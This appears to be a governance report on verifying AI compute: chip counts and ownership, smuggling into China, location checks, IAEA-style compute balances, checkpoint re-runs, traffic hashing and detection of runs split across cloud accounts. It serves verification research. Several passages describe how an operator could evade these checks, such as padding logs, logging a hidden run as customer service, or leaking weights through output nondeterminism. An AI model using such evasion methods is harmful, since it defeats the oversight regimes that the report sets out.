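Each AI chip needs a known amount of memory and packaging, so the early production steps can be checked against one another. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to convert chip sales into the wafers, packaging and memory used to make those chips. Because this estimate starts from sales, it isn't an independent count, and an auditor would have to compare it with the component makers' output.

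When a country's chip makers publish little, component supply can also set an upper limit on estimates of how many chips they make. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. The estimate allows for stockpiled and smuggled memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

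The main record of chip sales is Nvidia's accounts. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had $115.3 billion of data-centre revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, of which $102.3 billion came from computing hardware. Nvidia doesn't consistently break this revenue down by chip, so Epoch AI estimates the split from prices and management's comments to investors.

Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre. Sales also leave out Nvidia's inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Counting chips from the date of sale gives a safe upper limit, since it includes chips that aren't running yet, but it can assign them to the wrong owner.

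### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners database divides the chips sold since 2022 among their owners. About half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from the "hyperscalers", the largest cloud and internet companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). Nvidia publishes their combined share in most quarters but not each company's share, which Epoch AI takes from financial analysts. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's total revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales comes to about 21%.

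Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of chips is higher than their share of revenue. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

Epoch AI then compares the result with each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales at about 11%. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to about 13%. The change probably improves the estimate, but an auditor can no longer use Meta's capital spending to check it independently.

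The estimate for CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, has a much narrower range because CoreWeave has published both chip counts and power capacity. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip including the rest of the server equipment. For 2025 it published only the power. Epoch AI estimated which chip models CoreWeave was installing and how much power each needed, and from this estimated that 781,000 H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of the year, with a 90% range of 758,000 to 805,000. If customers rented the chips 80% of the time at assumed prices, this fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

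Epoch AI adds chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed, which brings the total to 852,000 H100-equivalents. It describes these as 79,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual type of AI chip), but the 79,000 is probably in H100-equivalents. Its own power figures imply only around 30,000 chips of newer GPU models, which would be equal to nearly 80,000 H100s.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's ownership data attribute rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear, even though they are among the largest users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading developer could use in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined.

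| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosures of power capacity, which rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. For the others, Epoch AI also uses financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies don't publish how they divide their chips between AI research, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

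An auditor who wants an upper limit should use the top of the range, which for OpenAI is a quarter above the median. The date of the chip count affects the estimate even more. OpenAI began 2025 with about 386,000 H100-equivalents, so if its capacity grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year. Multiplying the December figure by twelve months would give almost twice the computation OpenAI could have done in 2025.

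OpenAI reportedly used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. Halving its total would give a better estimate of the compute used for research and training, but not an upper limit, because OpenAI can move chips from serving customers to research or training. Adding the chips one company owns to the chips another uses can also count some chips twice. For example, SpaceX, which owns xAI, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

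As of early 2026, US export controls generally allowed Chinese companies to rent American chips in data centres outside China, so a count of the chips inside China understates what Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies, partly because the estimates vary so much without one.

### What "untraced" means

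Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to ask how many chips could be hidden. Of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" worldwide, they count 15.7 million as traced to a named company, 1.12 million as attributed to China and 3.36 million as belonging to other owners.

These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents and described it as around 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The traced part also fits. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview of its work on the subject, puts the share of the five hyperscalers at 71%. Taking 71% of 20.2 million and adding 550,000 for xAI and 852,000 for CoreWeave gives 15.7 million. The number of physical chips could be quite different, since Epoch AI counts one Google TPUv7 chip as about 2.3 H100s and an older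 Nvidia A100 as about a third of an H100.

The 3.36 million is a remainder that covers every buyer Epoch AI didn't estimate separately or chose to group together, so most of it probably isn't hidden. It includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the US, national laboratories and ordinary businesses that buy their own chips. It also includes Tesla, even though Tesla told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. Epoch AI had originally forgotten to subtract Oracle's chips from the remainder, and the April correction reduced it by about a million H100-equivalents.

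For most of the 15.7 million, "traced" means only that the number a company bought was inferred from its estimated share of Nvidia's revenue. It doesn't mean that anyone has seen the chips or knows which building they are in.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million untraced. They treat this as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster but don't explain how they reach that figure. The limit also assumes that known owners aren't hiding any chips. A hyperscaler with 3 million H100-equivalents that left 2% off its inventory would have 60,000 unreported, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days.

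### Smuggled chips

Chips smuggled into China are the best-documented of those missing from the official count. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Selling such chips within China is legal, so some resellers advertise openly.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes, drawing thousands of random values for the uncertain inputs. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order large volumes from server makers and send some on to China. As supporting evidence,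 CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count through 2025 and estimates it in two ways. On the export side, it collected allegations from indictments and the press, covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for cases that might be false or where the chips might not have reached China, then scaled up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each might handle and added an allowance for chips that bypass the sellers, which gave 700,000. Averaging the two simulations gave 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

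The export-side estimate depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts at about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. Epoch AI has no direct evidence for this rate and bases it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second is how far to believe two cases, those of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which account for 252,000 of the 282,000.

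In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors have accused several employees of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Prosecutors explicitly claim in the indictment that $510 million worth arrived, though other passages suggest they believe at least half of the servers did. The Megaspeed figure comes from comparing the company's imports with the stock found at its sites. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The 50,000 missing chips would equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents, but the gap alone doesn't show where they went, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China.

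Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, has made a third estimate. Epoch AI compares all three in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Period | CNAS | Zakaria | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

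The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS. Epoch AI's combined range may also be too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces the spread if their errors are unrelated, but both of these draw on several of the same cases and news reports.

Customs data provide a more independent test. According to Epoch AI's overview, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices implied by the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, roughly $15,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion gap would buy 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. That is a plausible share of the 660,000 for one route to account for. But this calculation assumes that the whole gap consists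 of AI servers, and two countries' customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone.

Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia's growing data-centre industry could account for much of this, so the increase doesn't by itself indicate smuggling.

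Searching for individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, around half a percent of the amount alleged in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and smugglers often don't name them. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers declared as computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The servers were worth about as much as the 50 shipments combined.

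Epoch AI estimates from customs data that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. The 1.12 million in the ownership data, which excludes smuggled chips, is 5.5% of 20.2 million. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises the share to about 9%. The two datasets cover different periods, so the match may be partly coincidence, but the official count alone seems too low.

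### Failed, retired and hidden chips

Totals based on cumulative sales include chips that have since failed or been scrapped. This overcount doesn't invalidate an upper limit, and so far it is probably small. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. If sales had tripled every year, scrapping every chip more than two years old would reduce the total by only about a ninth. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired half of its 2022 fleet during 2023 but will retire nothing in 2026, because demand for older chips is still strong.

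Failures matter more for a hidden stock that the owner can't replenish. If 5% of the chips fail each year, 77% still work after five years, but at 20% a year only a third do. An owner could also report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere, so an auditor would need to see the scrapped chips, or at least their serial numbers and proof of destruction.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk of AI causing human extinction, has drafted a treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence and bring existing chips into monitored data centres. A MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the count, because owners hid them beforehand or pooled large numbers of gaming chips. He says that nobody knows the number, and that he has seen no good estimates of how quickly chips wear out.

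The range is only a guess, but it overlaps with the smuggling estimates, and even its low end would matter under that treaty. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach that in a little over two days, and one of 500,000 could do so in about 67 minutes. The researcher is still optimistic that the remainder would be too small to be a major concern.

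### Registries and location checks

A registry of chips' serial numbers, owners and locations would replace much of this estimation. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them, and found that seven included a chip location registry but only two included measures to detect illegal trade in chips. They argue that a registry of new chips would work however low a treaty set its compute limit, because inspectors could follow every chip from the few factories that make them. Records of the millions of chips already sold would be much less complete, because they would rely mainly on owners' declarations.

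CNAS proposed a more modest version in June 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, could use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. This rule would have given investigators a record of Megaspeed's purchases and any declared resale, although a smuggler could leave the final transfer unreported.

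Location checks are meant to catch that step. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 km away. A check from a nearby server could prove that a chip in Malaysia wasn't in Beijing. Network delays can only make the chip look farther away, so they can cause false alarms but can't hide a move. Hiding a move would require extracting the key or having one chip sign on behalf of another.

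If a chip stops responding to location checks, it might be stolen, broken or switched off, and the checks don't show which. They also don't show who is renting the chip or what they are computing. CNAS suggested making regular proofs of location a condition of export licences, which would at least make the owner responsible for explaining why a chip stopped responding.

When CNAS made these proposals, US rules required neither the notices nor the proofs. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed mandatory location checks on exported AI chips. In September 2026, C4ADS was still calling for meaningful checks on end users after sale, which suggests that the existing checks were inadequate. Malaysia's government said in 2025 that it would tighten its rules after Washington asked it to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Monitoring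 arrivals gives an auditor a record of the chips that entered the country, but someone still has to count the chips in the data centres.

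## Reconciling chip capacity with declared work

An auditor who knows how many chips a site has can estimate how much computation they performed in a year, then subtract the jobs that the operator has reported. The result is the compute balance:

compute balance = estimated computation performed − declared work

Declared work has to include experiments, failed runs and serving customers, so it is usually much larger than the training total in a legal notification. Subtracting declared work from chip capacity leaves the unaccounted-for compute, which may be measurement error, research that the operator forgot to log, or a concealed training run. How large a concealed run could be depends on the error in this balance, and nuclear inspectors worked out long ago how to calculate that.

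### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that governments don't divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants into weapons. It compares the material that a plant should have with the material that is there. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) it calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

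For countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and someone has to explain any discrepancy. For powders and liquids, the IAEA expects some difference because the operator has to measure the material and every measurement has an error. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) contrasts money, which has its exact value printed on it, with a drum of uranium oxide, whose uranium content nobody can know exactly.

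An inspector can count chips by serial number, as with nuclear fuel assemblies. The operations chips perform are more like plutonium powder, which has to be measured, but they are harder to verify because they leave no stock. An inspector who doubts a plant's plutonium figure can measure what is in the store, while an auditor checking past operations depends on records made at the time.

To judge whether a gap matters, the IAEA estimates its standard error, which is how large a gap measurement error alone would typically produce. It expects 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, 1% at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, 4% in scrap stores and 25% in waste stores. Even 1% can be too much, because the IAEA counts just 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", enough that a bomb can't be ruled out. At a plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% standard error would be 80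 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The inspector also needs an alarm threshold low enough to catch real diversions but high enough to limit false alarms, in which the inspector concludes that material is missing when none is. The IAEA now gives 1% as an example of an acceptable false-alarm probability. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, it put the usual maximum at 5% and used two detection probabilities for planning inspections, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low").

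If measurement errors are normally distributed, the smallest diversion an inspector can detect 95% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, is 3.29 standard errors. Measurement error alone produces a gap of more than 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time, so the inspector sets the threshold there. A real diversion has to be 1.645 standard errors larger than the threshold to produce a gap above it 95% of the time.

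### A site with 100,000 H100s

Suppose that an operator runs 100,000 H100s for a year. The auditor estimates their utilisation at 40%, which gives about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with a standard error of 10%. The operator declares 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP of work, and the auditor trusts that figure to within a standard error of 5%. In units of 10²⁶ FLOP:

| | Amount | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated computation | 12.5 | 1.25 |
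| Declared work | 11.0 | 0.55 |
| Remainder | 1.5 | 1.37 |

If the two errors are independent, the auditor combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a combined error of 1.37. The remainder is therefore 1.1 standard errors, and an honest operator would show a remainder at least that large about 14% of the time. The remainder would disappear if the true utilisation had been 35% instead of 40%.

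But the remainder is also large enough to contain a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold. At a false-alarm probability of 5%, the auditor would raise an alarm only if the remainder exceeded 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The smallest diversion the auditor could detect with 95% probability is 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 36% of the site's total compute. If the operator had hidden a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the chance of an alarm would have been 18%, slightly below the level the IAEA called "low". At a false-alarm probability of 1%, it would have been under 6%.

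A remainder of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as much as 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of undeclared work, so the auditor can't rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP from the balance alone. With the same percentage errors, an auditor could reliably detect a run of that size only at sites with about 22,000 H100s or fewer. Using peak capacity instead of estimated use wouldn't help, because it would leave 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP unexplained, enough for twenty such runs.

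### Reducing the error

To detect a 10²⁶ FLOP run at the full site, the auditor needs a standard error of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.4% of the site's output. This is looser than what the IAEA expects of plutonium plants but much tighter than the 11% in the example. The table shows the effect of several improvements, again in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Change | Standard error | Smallest detectable run |
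|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37 | 4.5 |
| Error in estimated computation cut to 2% | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| Both errors cut to 2% | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| Twelve monthly balances added up, errors independent | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| Balances for ten separate sites added up, errors independent | 0.43 | 1.4 |
| Monthly or separate balances, same error in all of them | 1.37 | 4.5 |

Measuring utilisation, for example with the chips' activity counters or power meters, more than halves the size of the smallest detectable run. Most of the remaining error comes from the operator's records of declared work, so measuring the chips more accurately helps little unless those records improve too.

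Splitting the account by site helps most if the operator concentrates the hidden run in one place. Suppose the 100,000 chips are at ten sites of 10,000 each, and the auditor draws up a balance for each site. Ten tests produce more false alarms than one, so each site needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall probability of a false alarm at 5%. Even so, the auditor could detect 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work at any one site, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run would use about 80% of a site's annual output. If the operator spread the run evenly over all ten sites, each site's share would be 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than one standard error.

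Shorter periods work in a similar way. A 10²⁶ run that lasted three months would add 2.9 standard errors to each of three monthly balances. If the errors were independent, the auditor would have about a 94% chance of catching it in at least one. The IAEA distinguishes "abrupt" diversion from "protracted" diversion, in which someone removes a little at a time. An operator who isn't in a hurry can do the equivalent by running the hidden job slowly all year.

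The last row of the table matters most. Random errors vary between measurements and tend to cancel out, but systematic errors stay the same throughout a series, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce them. If a monthly error of 10% consists of a 6% random part and an 8% systematic part, the random part shrinks to 1.7% over twelve months, but the total error is still 8.2%.

Many of the likely errors in a compute estimate are systematic. The auditor may have used the peak rate for the wrong number format, missed some chips, borrowed a utilisation figure from a different kind of job, or not allowed for recomputation. Each of these mistakes would skew the estimates for every site and every month in the same direction. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a technical guide to these statistics, even biases behave like random errors over long enough periods. But at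 a data centre, this would require the causes of the bias to change many times, and they may not change at all during one year with one generation of chips.

Inspectors can estimate a systematic error by measuring standards, objects whose content they already know. Similarly, the site could run a job with a known number of operations, and the auditor could compare that number with the estimate their method produces. A constant bias also leaves a constant remainder, so an undeclared run that starts in June should appear as a jump in the remainder between May and June. A run that was already under way when the audit began would not produce this jump.

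### Checking the declared work

All of this assumes that the operator's records are honest apart from ordinary error. The IAEA separates two ways of concealing a diversion. In "diversion into MUF", the operator keeps truthful accounts and hopes that the missing material will pass for measurement error. In "diversion into D", the operator leaves the material in the accounts after removing it, and inspectors can find out only by measuring the containers themselves. (D stands for the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors'.)

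A data-centre operator could do the equivalent by logging a 10²⁶ FLOP training run as customer service. The remainder would then be zero, however accurate the auditor's meters were. To find the run, the auditor would have to check the declared jobs.

An auditor can start with the scheduler's log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of "compute accounting" based on such a registry. The operator records what its chips did, the auditor verifies the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 70 million chip-hours, which is 8% of the 876 million available at the invented site. The auditor would therefore have to confirm at least 92% of the log, or about 95% if the hidden run could reach 60% utilisation.

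Counting chip-hours avoids having to estimate the site's average utilisation, but an operator can pad the log. For example, it can record ten hours for a job that needs six and use the other four for undeclared work. To detect this, the auditor has to know how efficiently the job should have run.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) introduced the idea of checking training records by repeating part of the work. Shavit proposed that software built into the chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and that developers should keep enough information about each training run to prove how those weights were produced. Inspectors would then check a sample of chips and match the snapshots to declared runs.

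Developers already save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so that they can resume after a crash. An auditor can pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, obtain the code and training data for the steps between them, and train from the earlier one. If the result matches the later checkpoint, the declared work does produce it, and the auditor also learns how many operations that work takes. The match may not be exact, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and rounding then gives slightly different results.

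An auditor needs to repeat surprisingly little of the work. The IAEA calculates how many items to inspect as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones that a diverter would need and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. Suppose that the invented site's declared work consists of 10,000 equal segments, each of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. To disguise a 10²⁶ run, the operator has to falsify 910 of them. For a 95% chance of picking at least one, the auditor has to re-run 33 segments, a third of a percent of the total. That would take 1,000 H100s about three and a half months. Dividing the same work into a million segments leaves the sample at 33 but reduces the job to about a day.

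This calculation assumes that the auditor will recognise any false segment it samples. But an operator could overstate the compute used by every job by 10%. Every sample would then contain a false figure, but the auditor could detect this only by measuring a job's compute with an error below 10%. The operator could also design code and data that pass the re-run without matching what the chips did.

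A harder practical problem is where to re-run the declared work. The auditor needs the code, data and weights, which are among the operator's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides consider secure, but call this "a tall order".

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, gives the most detailed plan for combining such checks. The plan is to show that declared work is what the operator claims and complies with the rules, then that known data centres have done no other work and no hidden ones exist. The paper proposes six largely independent ways of doing this, each of which could in principle be enough on its own.

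| Layer | What it would provide | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of each chip's activity | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against a government |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips, to compare with declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Total compute, to compare with re-run jobs | Needs sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted clusters |
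| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Close to ready, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Close to ready, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | In use for other purposes, hard for third parties to check |

The sensor layer is a compute balance in which the declared work is checked by re-running it. Baker and colleagues list several problems that researchers must still solve before it would work. These include estimating how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster, which an auditor needs to catch padding, and detecting code or data designed to fool a re-run. They expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on such problems. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, but they depend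 on how many employees know about the hidden run and how loyal those employees are.

Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in 2024. They thought most of the approaches they studied needed years of research, though inspectors could often make up for missing technology with more physical access. They also suggested reducing how much work needs checking by limiting the network connections of some chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but an outside connection only fast enough for text. The group could serve customers, but it couldn't efficiently exchange the updates needed for a large training run. An auditor could then leave most of its chip-hours out of the search for such a run, as long as inspectors made sure nobody changed the wiring.

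### Recording a cluster's traffic

Re-running works only if the operator can't rewrite the records after learning which jobs the auditor has chosen. One safeguard is for the operator to hand over a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents, before the auditor chooses. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash, but finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. The hashes therefore commit the operator to the original files without revealing their contents.

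*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that sits on all of a data centre's links to the outside world, hashes all traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the auditor. The operator stores the data. Later, the auditor picks some hashes and the operator supplies the matching data to a secure facility, which replays the computation to check whether the declared job produces the recorded output. By the paper's calculation, 3,200 random challenges would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported 0.1% of the records, regardless of the amount of traffic.

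Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals, so the operator can confirm that the auditor receives only hashes. Both sides contribute to the random numbers the device uses.

The device is meant to stop the results of a hidden training run from leaving unnoticed, and doesn't detect the run directly. It has a large gap. When an auditor replays a model's answers, tiny numerical differences are normal, and an operator could use them to encode about 0.1 bits of secret information per token. In the worst case, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues think software that makes a model's output exactly reproducible could close most of this gap, and they cite DeepSeek's 2026 release of such software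 for a large production model.

So far, only a design and a software simulation exist. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. The designers argue that existing network equipment is fast enough and that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design relies on someone guarding the building, since an employee could otherwise carry the weights out on a disk.

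### Experiments and crashes

Even an honest operator's records will have gaps, mostly because of research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models. An auditor who subtracted only those final runs and the compute used to serve customers would therefore have found more than a third of OpenAI's compute spending unexplained.

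Under the European Commission's counting rule, a developer can leave much of this research out of a model's legal total, but the auditor needs it in the declared work. It is also hard to document, because researchers start many short jobs, abandon some, and may well delete the checkpoints to save space, after which nobody can re-run the jobs. Requiring operators to keep every checkpoint would solve this but take considerable storage. Keeping a random selection might be enough, provided the auditor makes the selection.

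Crashes also leave a gap between chip capacity and declared work. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's count of 419 interruptions for Llama 3 in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the hypothetical site would have about 48 a day. If a 10,000-chip job lost 15 minutes to waiting and repeated work each time, the site would lose 5% of its chip time for the year. That is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than half the size of the run the auditor is looking for.

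The IAEA calls entries that an operator can use to adjust the accounts in this way "MUF tuners". They include discarded material and transfers to waste, which can hide a diversion if inspectors don't verify them. An operator could try to hide a training run by exaggerating crashes and abandoned experiments, so an auditor should include both in the random checks.

### Runs split among cloud accounts

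A developer could also disguise a large run as many small jobs, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Cloud customers can spread these jobs over several accounts or providers so that no single job reaches a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid money-laundering checks. A developer can also run the jobs in parallel and have them exchange updates, or add fake activity to make training look like something else.

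Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies identify their customers and record, for each job, the hardware, the duration, the network speed between machines and the data going in and out. The cloud company first flags a job as potential training if it exceeds a threshold for total operations, operations per second or network speed. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest flagging jobs from 10²⁴. The company then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, combining those that follow one another and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the sum exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined rate is high enough to train a leading model within three or four years, the customer faces an inspection.

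The method uses the hardware's theoretical capacity, so fake activity can't hide a training run. A customer can add pointless work to a training job but can't reduce the number of operations the training requires. Splitting the job into a sequence of smaller jobs doesn't help either, because their operations still add up.

False alarms could be a serious problem, though. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years takes the peak capacity of only about 1,070 H100s, which would cost about $19 million a year to rent at $2 per chip-hour. Many companies that aren't training leading models can afford that. Seferis and Fist assume that unnecessary inspections won't cost too much because few companies can finance a frontier model, but their thresholds would apply to far more companies than that.

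The sums also depend on accurate customer records. The published method adds up jobs under one customer's identity, so a developer that used shell companies would escape detection unless identity checks linked those companies. Seferis and Fist assume that cloud companies may share reports with one another or with a central body, which they say happens only partially today. They argue for their claims but don't test the method on real workloads. Public datasets of cloud jobs aren't representative of how leading models are trained.

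Seferis and Fist identify one case in which the method would fail: parallel training with almost no communication between the parts. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, researchers reduced communication about 500-fold, but with models of at most a billion parameters and just four servers of eight chips each. Seferis and Fist doubt this would hide a frontier run, since the remaining traffic would still be large and follow a regular pattern.

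A rough calculation makes this less reassuring. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the parts exchanged that much 500,000 times during training, the total would be an exabyte (a million terabytes), and a 500-fold reduction would leave 2,000 terabytes. Over 100 days, that averages just under 2 gigabits per second, about 2% of a single 100-gigabit link. A cloud company could measure this traffic, but a customer with a busy online service might send as much for ordinary reasons. If such training becomes practical for the largest models, Seferis and Fist expect regulators may need verification built into the chips.

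## Estimating computation from electricity use

The compute balance for the hypothetical site of 100,000 H100s assumed 40% utilisation. An electricity meter could replace part of that assumption with a measurement, because every operation uses energy and an auditor can meter a site's supply without relying on the operator's software. Metered energy can also help an auditor estimate how many chips are in a building they haven't been allowed to inspect. But the energy per operation varies widely with what the chips are doing, and the operator controls most of the factors that cause this variation.

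### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI estimates the peak power of a computing site as

site power = rated power per chip × number of chips × server overhead × cooling overhead

A chip's rated power is the most it should draw according to its manufacturer, which is 700 watts for an H100. The server overhead of 1.82 accounts for the ordinary processors, network switches and storage around the chips. The cooling overhead, known as power usage effectiveness, is the site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. In 2023 it averaged 1.14 at specialised AI data centres in the US and 1.43 at US data centres in general. With the 1.14 figure, each H100 needs about 1,450 watts of site capacity, close to the 1,472 watts implied by CoreWeave's disclosures, so a 100-megawatt site can power about 69,000 H100s.

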